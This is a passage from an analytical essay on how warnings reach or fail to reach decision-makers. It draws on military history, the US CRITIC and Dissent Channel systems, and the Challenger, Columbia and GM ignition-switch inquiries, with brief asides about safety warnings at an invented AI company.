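In the spring of 1962, Mao learned through intelligence channels that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, might be preparing to invade the mainland. Jost says in the ChinaTalk interview that Mao called a series of meetings in which military officers and diplomats spoke fairly openly. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. China publicly mobilised troops, but it also asked the United States about its intentions through a diplomatic channel in Warsaw. Washington replied, with President Kennedy's personal approval, that it was not backing an invasion. The Chinese foreign ministry sent the cable containing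 this reply to Mao and to other senior politicians, military leaders and the intelligence service, so no single aide could have kept it from him. Mao held back from using force.

By 1969, Mao Zedong had spent years attacking officials he thought were not revolutionary enough, and the Cultural Revolution had wrecked communication between him and the foreign policy agencies. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting a show of force to make Moscow back down. Some Chinese diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so serious. The Soviet Union escalated instead, and by autumn it was making veiled nuclear threats.

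Jost also said in the interview that once a leader has cut officials off, they try to find out what the boss thinks and look for information that confirms it. If they can do neither, they write something so bland that it will be safe whatever happens. A rational leader could ignore their reports, as the leader in Crawford and Sobel's model does when an aide is too biased. But Jost argued that people enjoy hearing that they are right and don't discount such reports enough, so a leader surrounded by frightened officials may end up more confident than one with no officials at all.

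Jost's American case is similar, though fear played a smaller part. President Lyndon Johnson moved decisions about Vietnam from the National Security Council to small Tuesday lunches. By the time the bombing campaign began in 1965, several rounds of war games had predicted that escalation would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the south. Jost argues that Johnson's institutions kept findings like this from properly informing the decision.

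### How far to trust the comparison

The measure of miscalculation is only partly consistent with Jost's own warning about outcomes. A state can start a crisis on good information and still fail through bad luck. Averaging over many crises reduces this problem but does not remove it if leaders with fragmented institutions also start crises that are harder to win.

Leaders choose their institutions, so an insecure or reckless leader may both shut out the agencies and start foolish crises, in which case better institutions alone would not have saved him. Comparing Mao in 1962 with Mao in 1969 helps isolate the effect of institutions because the leader and the regime were the same, but much else had changed. ChinaTalk's interviewer suggested that the disastrous Great Leap Forward had made Mao more cautious in 1962, and that ideology was again driving him by 1969. Jost agreed that ideology matters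 but replied that it is partly tied to the institutions, since the Cultural Revolution also narrowed what officials could safely say.

Mastro objects that the case studies treat information as clearer than it was. They are meant to show that leaders could have avoided mistakes by using what their officials already knew, but officials often have incomplete evidence and disagree about what it means. The Korean case supports her objection, because no adviser in Tokyo had an accurate count of the Chinese troops. She adds that leaders can receive accurate intelligence and still distort it to fit their beliefs, as Haig did with Macdonogh's estimates. It is also unclear which kinds of bureaucracy can gather information fastest, or how much a leader needs before deciding. A long discussion among rival agencies would not have helped Rundstedt on D-Day.

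The data also leave out much that matters for warnings. They cover crises that a state started, whereas Germany in 1944 and Israel in 1973 were waiting for others to attack. They do not count cases where advisers talked a leader out of starting a crisis, so the results may understate the value of good advice. Because the data describe rules and agencies, they cannot show how often an individual chief of staff or intelligence officer holds a message back.

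### Why leaders choose to know less

Jost argues that political fear leads leaders to avoid integrated institutions, even if these work better. Officials who share information and argue in front of the leader become better able to oppose the leader in public, or even to organise a coup. Leaders therefore tend to accept integrated institutions only when they don't see their officials as a threat. Leaders who feel threatened tend to shut the agencies out if their own survival depends mainly on domestic politics. If foreign dangers are pressing, they are more likely to listen to each agency separately.

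This helps explain why the arrangements change so often. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another. Most of them had already been in office for years, and more than a third did it more than once. A growing fear of subordinates might produce that pattern, but a fixed personality or management style would not.

Hitler's control of the armoured reserve and MacArthur's distance from the CIA both fit the idea that leaders help create their own bottlenecks. Fear of a military coup can give a leader a motive to do this, and a chief executive who thinks the safety staff might take their case to the board or the press has a milder version of that motive.

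## How commanders and governments built routes around their own staffs

To keep any single aide from deciding what they knew, other leaders have added ways for people to reach them instead of shutting officials out. Some of these arrangements served the leaders well, but the right of certain German officers to report to the emperor in person gave so many people a private hearing that nobody could coordinate the country's plans.

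### Officers sent to look

The oldest of these methods is what the military historian Martin van Creveld called the "directed telescope" in *Command in War* (1985). Reports that pass through several headquarters become more uniform and less informative because each level fits them to a standard form. A commander therefore also needs a source of information that he can direct at any part of the enemy, the ground or his own army to answer the question he has at that moment. In practice, this was usually a young officer whom the commander trusted and sent to look.

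*The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985; reissued by the US Army in 1991) traces how commanders got information from outside their own staffs, from Alexander the Great to the Israeli army. Napoleon found that his subordinates' reports lacked detail, often omitted morale and leadership, and were sometimes biased. He kept generals as aides for large missions and six to thirteen junior officers for narrower ones. He told one aide, Lebrun, to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, guns, wagons, stores and hospitals, and on the rumours in the camp. He told another, Bertrand, to check the preparations for a river crossing and find out whether a surprise attack could take the fortress of Hanau.

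The best-documented example is Field Marshal Montgomery's use of liaison officers in 1944 and 1945. Six to eight of them, mostly majors, lived at his forward headquarters and drove out each day to different parts of the front. All had fought, and most held medals for bravery. Montgomery told one of them, a Canadian named Dick Malone, to bring back exact details and "no highlights". Malone had to find out where the forward patrols really were, how much ammunition the front line had, how many men the unit had lost, and what its commander had done that day and planned for the next. The officers then reported to Montgomery in person, and he cross-examined them. Winston Churchill watched one of these sessions, which took nearly two hours, and valued it as a check on the reports from the headquarters.

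Montgomery could ask each liaison officer how he knew what he claimed, which recovered some of what a written summary loses. Griffin mentions, with some surprise, that most of these officers had no ambition for a military career. They therefore had little reason to flatter anyone, unlike Tullock's official, who flatters because he wants promotion.

Using aides as a telescope also takes little of the commander's attention, since he chooses where to look and does not have to hear everyone who wants to speak to him. General Sherman, who used young aides this way in the American Civil War, asked his subordinate commands for only one regular report, on troop strength, three times a month.

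A commander mostly sends observers where he already suspects something. Napoleon partly avoided this by telling Lebrun to add anything else that might interest him. Montgomery's officers did not prevent his failure at the Dutch bridges in 1944. In the invented company, the chief executive could have asked an engineer from another team to spend a day reading the raw test logs, but the line in her briefing about logging gave her no reason to.

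### What the observers cost

The people being observed often resented it. In the Second World War a British regiment called Phantom posted patrols at the front to radio news directly to higher headquarters. One senior American officer in Normandy greeted his Phantom officer by asking what the hell he was doing there. General Patton set up a similar service in his own army, and some of his subordinates compared its officers to the Gestapo. His patrols bypassed corps headquarters, so army headquarters was often better informed than the corps, which made the resentment worse. Phantom avoided some of this by letting corps and division headquarters receive the same messages at the same time.

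Both services adopted rules to calm people down. Phantom officers had to report facts without their own conclusions and name the source of every message. Patton's officers needed approval from the division's operations officer, or someone responsible in his section, before sending anything. Acceptance grew, and towards the end of the war some divisions asked for patrols. But Patton's rule let the division act as gatekeeper over the people observing it. That does little harm when a message gives the position of a tank column, but it could do a lot when the message is about the division's own mistakes.

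Observers with too much authority caused a different problem. In the First World War, the French commander Joseph Joffre sent captains and majors to inspect his formations, and many commanders lost their posts after these officers gave them bad reports. Griffin treats this as an abuse of the system. The dismissals must also have tempted the remaining commanders to prepare carefully for the next visit.

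Some observers also misjudged what they saw. Griffin writes that commanders sometimes lost battles because they took such reports at face value. The most debated example is from the Battle of the Marne in September 1914. The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch to visit his armies with only spoken instructions. Hentsch found the commander of the Second Army gloomy and expected his army to fall back. The next day he told the neighbouring First Army to retreat as well, although its staff believed they were winning. An army inquiry cleared him in 1917, but historians still dispute whether he threw away a victory or prevented a disaster, and how much authority Moltke had given him.

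Griffin concluded that the value of these systems far outweighed the trouble they caused. He wrote at the request of an army office that wanted historical support for using such officers, and he chose cases for which his college had sources. He contrasts the British on the Somme in 1916, who had no working system of this kind, with the Germans, whose staff officers visited the front weekly with a questionnaire. The Germans still lost the war, so the contrast supports only the narrower claim that their headquarters knew more about conditions at the front.

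### The right to see the emperor

In imperial Germany, the holders of certain posts had the right of immediate access, which let them report directly to the emperor. In the empire's early days, only the war minister and the generals commanding the army corps had this right, according to Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*. The chief of the General Staff, who planned for war, gained it permanently in 1883. The number of holders rose under Wilhelm I and again under Wilhelm II, who came to the throne in 1888. By then they included the chancellor, the heads of the emperor's military and naval cabinets, the leading naval officers and the president of the military court. The corps commanders alone eventually numbered more than twenty. During the First World War, the deputy generals who ran the corps districts at home also had the right, according to 1914-1918-Online's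 *Stellvertretendes Generalkommando*.

Holding the right did not guarantee a private conversation. Alfred von Waldersee, a chief of the General Staff who was close to Wilhelm II, saw him alone. His successor, Alfred von Schlieffen, was not a friend, and apparently never saw the emperor without the war minister and the head of the Military Cabinet in the room. Aides-de-camp who held no high office saw Wilhelm almost daily and raised political business with him. The senior diplomat Friedrich von Holstein compared them to "an organized secondary government".

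After such a conversation, the emperor could decide whether to tell the war minister or the chancellor what he had heard. Wilhelm liked this arrangement because it kept any one subordinate from becoming too powerful. In 1889 he split the navy's leadership into three, and ten years later he abolished its High Command. The historian Lambi argues that this left frictions only Wilhelm could resolve. Wilhelm left them unresolved, and Mombauer describes him as having neither the patience nor the skill for important business and occupying himself with parades and changes of uniform. The army and navy did not coordinate their strategies, and Germany spent heavily on a fleet although a future war would be decided on land.

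Germany also had no committee above the armed services where someone could have noticed the gaps. For example, according to Grawe (2020), in *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)*, the chancellor knew that the army meant to march through Belgium, but Moltke hid from him that the plan began with a surprise attack on Liège. This badly restricted the government's room for diplomacy during the July 1914 crisis.

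People with direct access to a leader could still mislead him. In 1915 and 1916 the chancellor and the navy each lobbied Wilhelm over whether submarines should sink merchant ships without warning, and policy changed several times. Admiral Tirpitz, who wanted the attacks, manipulated the figures for available submarines. When this came out, he lost the emperor's confidence and his job.

This was a siloed institution in Jost's sense, since none of the agencies could check the others. Each additional person with the right of direct access gave Wilhelm another account to consider and could also win a decision from him in private. A more diligent emperor would have done better, but he would still have had to compare dozens of accounts himself. In wartime Wilhelm largely stopped trying, which Grawe attributes partly to his lack of interest and partly to what his subordinates chose to tell him,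 so even these direct routes did not keep him well informed.

### Ten minutes to Washington

The American CRITIC system is a direct route reserved for urgent intelligence. President Eisenhower pushed for it after a run of late warnings. *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, a National Security Agency history, recounts that he learned of the Soviet satellite Sputnik a day after its launch in October 1957. During the crises of 1956, an alert from the agency's director had taken seven hours to leave the building.

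Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified CIA article, gives delivery times for urgent intelligence before and after the system began. An autumn 1957 study of reporting on a crisis between Turkey and Syria found that officials had handled many critical items as routine traffic. Some took more than 24 hours to reach the White House. The most urgent messages took an average of nine and a half hours to get from their writers abroad to intelligence users in Washington. The new system began on 21 July 1958. The average soon fell to about an hour and a half, and by the end of the first year to an hour or less.

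These averages measure delivery to intelligence users, not to the White House. Headquarters staff could still evaluate a message before passing it to the president's staff, and Tidwell gives no average for that last step. The earlier average also comes from a single crisis, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

The current rules date from early 2015, when the Director of National Intelligence issued a new directive (Aftergood, 2015, *DNI Issues Directive on “Critical Information”*). The directive, ODNI's *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, allows any US government official in the intelligence community to originate a message about a possible threat so serious that the president and the National Security Council need to know immediately. Examples include the outbreak of a war that affects vital American interests, the assassination of a world leader, and a cyberattack that disrupts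 essential services. An official who is unsure whether an event is serious enough, or whether the report is true, should send the message anyway.

The National Security Agency controls the communications facilities, according to a declassified CIA document, and the aim is to deliver messages within ten minutes. In the original network, a device called a shunt box recognised a specific combination of letters at the start of a message and opened the circuits all the way to Washington. Nothing else could enter that path until the message had passed. Without this override, a warning would have waited behind routine traffic, which caused much of the delay to the items in the 1957 study. Messages also went to all the main intelligence agencies at once, so no single agency could hold one back.

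Tidwell's list of early problems includes a message of about 3,000 code groups, which would have tied up the line for half an hour or more at the speeds of the time, 60 to 100 words a minute. In another case, a writer trying to reach the top faster addressed a message personally to General Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Staff woke Twining in the middle of the night, and nobody else could have the message until he released it.

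Some people at headquarters also expected every CRITIC message to carry momentous news. But several categories covered small signs of Soviet hostility that meant something only when combined, which only Washington could do. The field officer therefore had to decide only whether a report fitted a category, and could leave Washington to work out what it meant. That decision is much easier than the one facing the invented engineer, who felt she had to explain the four test runs before anyone would listen.

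CRITIC can accept doubtful messages because it is limited to a few kinds, but somebody must have thought of those kinds beforehand. Most of the examples in the 2015 directive are events already under way, which are easier to recognise than the ambiguous signs that come before them.

### Making advisers argue

The political scientist Alexander George thought presidents needed organised disagreement more than faster messages. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that advisers with different views argue them out in front of the president before he decides. He was worried about advisers who settle their differences privately and present a unanimous recommendation, presidents who depend on one channel of information, and plans whose assumptions only their supporters have examined, such as the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion.

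George set three conditions. First, the advisers need roughly comparable influence, expertise, information, staff and bargaining skill, or the strongest department will win regardless of the merits. Second, the president, or someone acting for him, must supervise the debate. Third, there must be enough time for it. A safety team of five people facing a product division of five hundred would fail the first condition even if both attended the meeting.

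George assigned supervision to a "custodian", normally the national security adviser. The custodian strengthens the weaker side, finds someone to argue for an unpopular option and opens new sources of information. George wanted the custodian to stay out of the debate, since a custodian who favours one policy has a reason to leave its opponents weak.

He also wanted advocates who believed what they argued. James Thomson, who had worked on President Johnson's National Security Council staff, described in 1968 how officials "domesticated" George Ball, an under secretary of state who opposed escalation in Vietnam. They treated Ball as the house devil's advocate, listened politely and felt that they had heard the other side.

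I. M. Destler replied to George in the same issue of the journal, with the phrase "limits and costs" in his title. It is hard for the custodian to stay neutral, because an aide with enough standing to manage cabinet members will usually have views of their own, and the president will usually ask for them. Open argument also takes up a leader's time and gives the losing side material to leak. A leader who finds it unpleasant can avoid it by holding meetings like Johnson's Tuesday lunches.

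Jost found that states miscalculate less often when agencies advise the leader together, which gives some support to George's scheme. Jost did not measure whether the advisers were evenly matched or whether anyone acted as custodian, so the finding doesn't test the full scheme.

### The Dissent Channel

The US State Department opened its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for diplomats who disagree with a policy and cannot get their superiors to consider their objections. Under the rules in force in 2021, messages went to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary of state. The office had to pass each message to the secretary and other senior officials, acknowledge it within two working days, and normally send the writer a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Nobody could require the writer to get an ambassador's approval before sending a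 message, and the rules forbade retaliation.

Diplomats have usually sent only a handful of dissent messages a year, with occasional surges. The best-known early case was in April 1971, when Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a protest by his staff members against Washington's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon was using Pakistan as a go-between with China and kept his policy, and Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. In 2017, about a thousand people signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary suggested they could "get with the program" or leave.

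All three messages opposed a policy the president had already chosen, so their failure is not surprising. The Kabul message of 13 July 2021 was closer to a warning. About two dozen embassy officials wrote that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The department said Secretary of State Antony Blinken had read the message and replied. On 14 July the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but officials had been preparing these for weeks, so the timing is weak evidence that the message had any effect. Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days after the message and before the ordinary deadline for a reply.

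The historian Hannah Gurman argued in *The Dissent Papers* (2012) that the State Department set up its Dissent Channel partly to contain dissent and keep it out of the newspapers. Outsiders can't tell how often the channel has done more than that, because its messages are confidential and the public mostly hears about the ones that leaked. Officials who won their argument through the channel had no reason to leak it.

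### What the better designs have in common

Of these designs, Montgomery's liaison officers and CRITIC have the best track records, although the public evidence on CRITIC covers its speed, not what presidents did with the messages. In both cases, somebody decided beforehand what the route was for. Malone had a list of questions and the field officer had a list of categories, which kept the volume low enough for recipients to deal with everything they received. German generals, by contrast, could and did raise any subject with the emperor.

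Montgomery's majors also had little to gain from changing the message, because they did not command the units they described. The shunt box could not reword anything. Tirpitz, by contrast, was reporting on his own submarines to support his own plan.

Both routes also ran alongside the ordinary reports, so other people could compare the two. Montgomery had the headquarters' version of the day's fighting as well as his officers', and several agencies saw each CRITIC message at the same time. This comparison is the part of George's scheme that the emperor's private audiences lacked.

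The Dissent Channel requires a reply and forbids retaliation, and both rules would have helped the other devices. But it mostly carries opinions, and a leader is more likely to change course over a fact she didn't know than over an argument she has already rejected. Phantom's rule of sending facts with a named source would suit a safety warning better. Some people have proposed that AI projects copy these devices, and Phantom's rule is probably the easiest part to copy.

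None of the designs lasted without support from the top. After 1945 a board under Patton recommended that the US Army keep its information service in peacetime, but the army disbanded the liaison units to save men and money. The National Security Agency proposed a fast worldwide network in 1952, but the army, navy and air force had other uses for the money and the relay stations were never built. The three services cooperated only after Eisenhower ordered them to.

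## What accident inquiries found at NASA and General Motors

Investigators can question the people who handled a warning, and collect their notes and emails, within months of an accident. The inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents, and into a faulty ignition switch at General Motors (GM), therefore show more precisely than most military histories where warnings stopped. NASA and GM already had formal procedures for raising safety problems.

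### The objection to a cold launch

NASA split authority over a shuttle launch into four levels, with Level I the highest. Contractors certified their own hardware at Level IV, and project managers reviewed it at Level III. The manager of the whole shuttle programme was at Level II, and the head of space flight at headquarters was at Level I. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed its work at Level III.

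On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that Challenger would probably launch the next morning in freezing weather. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct what happened that night.

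During a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. He suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and did not tell Aldrich.

A longer call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's team left the call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that they were persuading no one. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to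 take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't.

By launch time, people at different levels had heard very different versions of the argument.

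| Level | Who | What they had heard |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol's managers and engineers | The whole argument and the reversal |
| III | Mulloy and Reinartz at Marshall | The original recommendation, the data and the reversal |
| Outside the launch chain | William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had objected, but everyone now agreed |
| II | Aldrich | Nothing about the objection |
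| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Nothing about the objection |

A member of the Commission asked Reinartz whether he was the person who had decided "not to escalate" the matter to Level II, and he said he was. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the people in charge had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. NASA had also missed earlier opportunities to inform Aldrich. Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on launching with the O-ring problem for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew. In the summer of 1985, Marshall had discussed the joints directly with headquarters, leaving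 Aldrich out. A direct channel can therefore leave intermediate managers uninformed if senior leaders assume they already know.

### Vaughan's challenge to the Commission

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger for about ten years. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which summarises her 1996 book, she concluded that few people hid anything and that the managers largely followed NASA's rules. She rejected the explanation that they had knowingly overridden the engineers because of schedule and budget pressure.

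She explained this with two ideas. In normalisation of deviance, people gradually come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal. NASA's design did not allow for any hot-gas damage to the O-rings. When damage occurred, engineers looked for the cause and made repairs, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. In structural secrecy, specialised jobs, reporting rules and the volume of paperwork keep people from knowing things, even when nobody is trying to conceal them. For example, the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it produced no anomaly reports for Aldrich to read.

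A phone call at about 11:30 that night strongly supports her argument. Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich and discussed rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters. NASA's written launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the O-rings. Mulloy did not mention the two-hour dispute that had just ended. He testified that it was a Level III issue and that Level III had resolved it.

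But the rules did not forbid him to mention it. That afternoon, the launch managers had asked everyone to call about any problem, and Lovingood had suggested telling Aldrich. Vaughan's account explains why Mulloy and Reinartz could think their silence was proper, but it doesn't fully excuse them. The two readings also suggest different remedies, because new managers might have changed Marshall's habit of containing problems but would have inherited the same list of reportable problems.

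Mulloy also argued that NASA had already flown 24 times under the existing criteria. This was weaker evidence than it sounded, because even if each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

The group on the call looked mainly at flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter much. Nobody compared these flights with the undamaged ones. The Commission later did, and found damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every launch below 61°F. A table of all the flights might have given Boisjoly the figures that Marshall kept asking him for.

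### Three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell whether it had caused damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three requests to have the military photograph the wing in orbit.

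Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager, for pictures on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a manager at a contractor asked Lambert Austin, a senior engineer at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, what it would take to get them. The same day, Rodney Rocha, who co-led the engineers assessing the damage, emailed the head of shuttle engineering at Johnson to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

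Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, and on the morning of 22 January the military began looking for suitable cameras. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team running the flight, about the request. She asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and the managers said they did not. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

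She was also concerned that turning the shuttle for the camera would interrupt experiments. Notes from that day record her as saying that NASA couldn't do anything about damage even if it saw some. She later told reporters that she had never received a formal request (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). Rocha's email had gone up the engineering side of the organisation, not through the managers running the flight. The Board found that those managers relied on informal advice themselves, particularly from an expert on heat-resistant tiles who expected only minor damage. But the foam had broken a carbon panel on the front of the wing, and carbon panels were outside his expertise.

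The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of their own request, although it was partly a response to the other requests. A contractor's manager had told them they needed to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. They could not show that need without knowing how bad the damage was, and they wanted the pictures to find that out. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day another official offered to pursue the request through mission control, but Rocha declined. He thought the managers would not change their minds without better data.

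### From slides to a spoken summary

On 24 January so many engineers came to hear the damage assessment that some stood in the hallway. The assessment team had used a computer model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. Crater predicted that the foam had gone through the tiles, but the team judged that the model overstated the damage and concluded that the shuttle could land safely.

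The Board criticised the slides for playing down these assumptions. It published an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, of a slide whose title stated that the test data indicated "conservatism". The bottom of the slide noted that the foam was far larger than anything in the tests. The Board also objected to NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers.

An hour later a manager named Don McCormack summarised the briefing for Ham's team, without the slides. He said there was a lot of uncertainty, but he did not explain that Crater was being used far outside its tested range. Ham restated the result as no "catastrophic damage", and the official minutes left out the foam. This is an example of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption, and it took about two hours. The engineers themselves had concluded that the shuttle was safe, so better slides might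 not have changed the decision, but the photographs could have shown the engineers that they were wrong.

The Board also found that one person handled good and bad news differently. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear engineer at NASA's Langley center, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He shared his most worrying scenarios with his own managers and a few engineers at Johnson, but his favourable results went to a wider group there. That fits a reluctance to pass on bad news better than a need to be brief.

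Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. At the Board's request, NASA studied whether it could have saved them. By working around the clock, it might have launched the shuttle Atlantis between 10 and 15 February, before the crew's air became unbreathable. NASA judged this difficult but feasible if managers had known about the damage before the seventh day of the flight. NASA cancelled the pictures on the seventh day, so acting on Page's request on the second day would have helped far more than approving Rocha's.

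NASA's managers had been reassured by 112 flights without serious foam damage. By the same calculation as for Challenger, that record was still compatible with a risk of about 2.6% per flight. The Board saw the same normalisation of deviance in both accidents. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing them, so the Board's view is not independent support for her theory.

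### What NASA changed

After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters office to monitor safety independently. By 2003 the shuttle programme was paying for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found one official whose duties included assessing his own activities. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam that had struck Columbia but did not challenge the analysis. NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures of the shuttle in orbit and left the decision to the shuttle managers.

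The Board wanted a technical authority with its own budget, which would decide exceptions to safety requirements without having to meet a launch date. NASA set one up and reorganised it in 2006, so that engineering, safety and medical officials could overrule or appeal a programme manager's technical decisions. It also adopted a formal dissent process, in which people who cannot settle a disagreement write down the facts and both positions and take them to the next level up, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator.

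There is some evidence that this got warnings through to the people in charge. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they feared more foam would break off. The administrator heard their objections but launched anyway, partly because the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. In February 2009, after a review that lasted nearly 14 hours, managers postponed another flight because engineers were not satisfied with the analysis of a fuel-system valve. In both cases, the people in charge knew about the disagreement before they decided.

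The changes did not end normalisation of deviance, and a dissent path does little for a problem that nobody thinks is worth a formal investigation. In July 2013 an astronaut's helmet filled with water during a spacewalk from the space station, and he could have drowned. Water had also leaked into his helmet a week earlier, but the team had blamed a drink bag. NASA's own inquiry found that people had come to regard small amounts of water in helmets as normal. It also found that flight controllers were reluctant to start a formal anomaly investigation because it took so much work.

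### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which stalled the engine and meant the airbags might not inflate in a crash. An engineer had approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. GM did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. The lawyer Anton Valukas investigated the delay for the company, and Insurance Journal (2014) summarizes his findings as 11 years of missteps.

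By 2005 GM had received complaints about stalling. Engineers classified the problem as one of customer convenience because a driver could still steer and brake, and a committee closed the matter without fixing the switch. This classification contributed much to the harm, because GM treated inconveniences less urgently than safety defects. One committee that considered changes included engineers from different parts of the car. Their role, according to Valukas (2014) in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, was to recognise whether a problem in one system affected another, but they did not recognise the link between the switch and the airbags.

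In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger version without changing the part number, so later investigators could not understand why newer cars had fewer failures. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt found the explanation. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas's complaint that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" while the identity of any decision-maker remained "impenetrable".

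GM's lawyers had other evidence from the claims they were settling over crashes in which the airbags had failed. Outside lawyers warned them that juries might award punitive damages. But only settlements above $5 million needed the general counsel's approval, a rule meant to save his time. These cases settled for $5 million or less, so he did not see the pattern. GM had also trained employees to use bland words, such as "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem". Some did not take notes in safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want them to.

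Valukas concluded that Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, learned of the defect only when GM decided on the recall at the end of that month. He cleared her and the general counsel and found no deliberate cover-up. This part of his report calls for caution because his law firm already worked for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of leaving out evidence that top management had regarded stalling as a safety defect. In a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, GM paid $900 million and admitted that it had failed to tell regulators about a deadly defect that some employees had known about since the spring of 2012. That admission makes it hard to attribute the last two years of delay to mere confusion between committees, though it does not show that Barra knew.

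GM promised to act on all of Valukas's recommendations, and General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014) announced that 15 employees had left. GM had already appointed a vice president for vehicle safety with direct access to senior management and started the Speak Up for Safety programme, which encouraged employees to report hazards. GM recalled about 30 million vehicles in 2014, far more than in a normal year. These recalls are weak evidence that the programme worked, because prosecutors and Congress were watching the company and it had strong reasons to clear its backlog anyway. A better test would be how many hazards employees reported in later years, when GM was under less scrutiny, and how long GM took to deal with them.

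### What a trail of messages leaves out

An inquiry can establish who received a message, when, and in what words. Emails made this easier in the Columbia inquiry than in the Challenger inquiry, where the Commission had to rely heavily on testimony from people whose reputations were at stake. The Commission also needed someone to tell it about the teleconference, and the Online Ethics Center credits Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued for delay, with doing so.

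Accident inquiries start from a failure, so they cannot easily show how often managers had been right to drop similar warnings. NASA's list of critical shuttle parts and hazards had 5,396 entries in 2003, and investigators read it already knowing which entry mattered. The same limitation applies to histories of famous defeats and to inquiries into other single failures, including OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

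Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened, and they rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. To an investigator, Rocha's unsent email looks like an obvious warning, but in January 2003 it would have been one opinion among many, from a man who accepted four days later that the shuttle could land safely.

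The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, also examined a warning about ice on the launch pad, which played no part in the accident. On the morning of the launch, the company Rockwell told NASA that it could not assure that it was safe to fly because of the ice. Aldrich consulted his engineers and went ahead with the launch. The Commission still called his decision questionable, because nobody knew what the ice would do.

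The best protection against hindsight bias is to judge a decision by what people knew at the time, as the Commission did there. By that standard, Reinartz and Ham still made poor decisions. Reinartz could have told Aldrich about the O-rings in a call he was making anyway, and Ham could have asked the engineers why they wanted a photograph. Either step would have been worth taking even if the warning had probably been false. The GM committee's 2005 decision is harder to judge, because a recall would have been expensive and the committee's members had not realised that a stall could disable the airbags.

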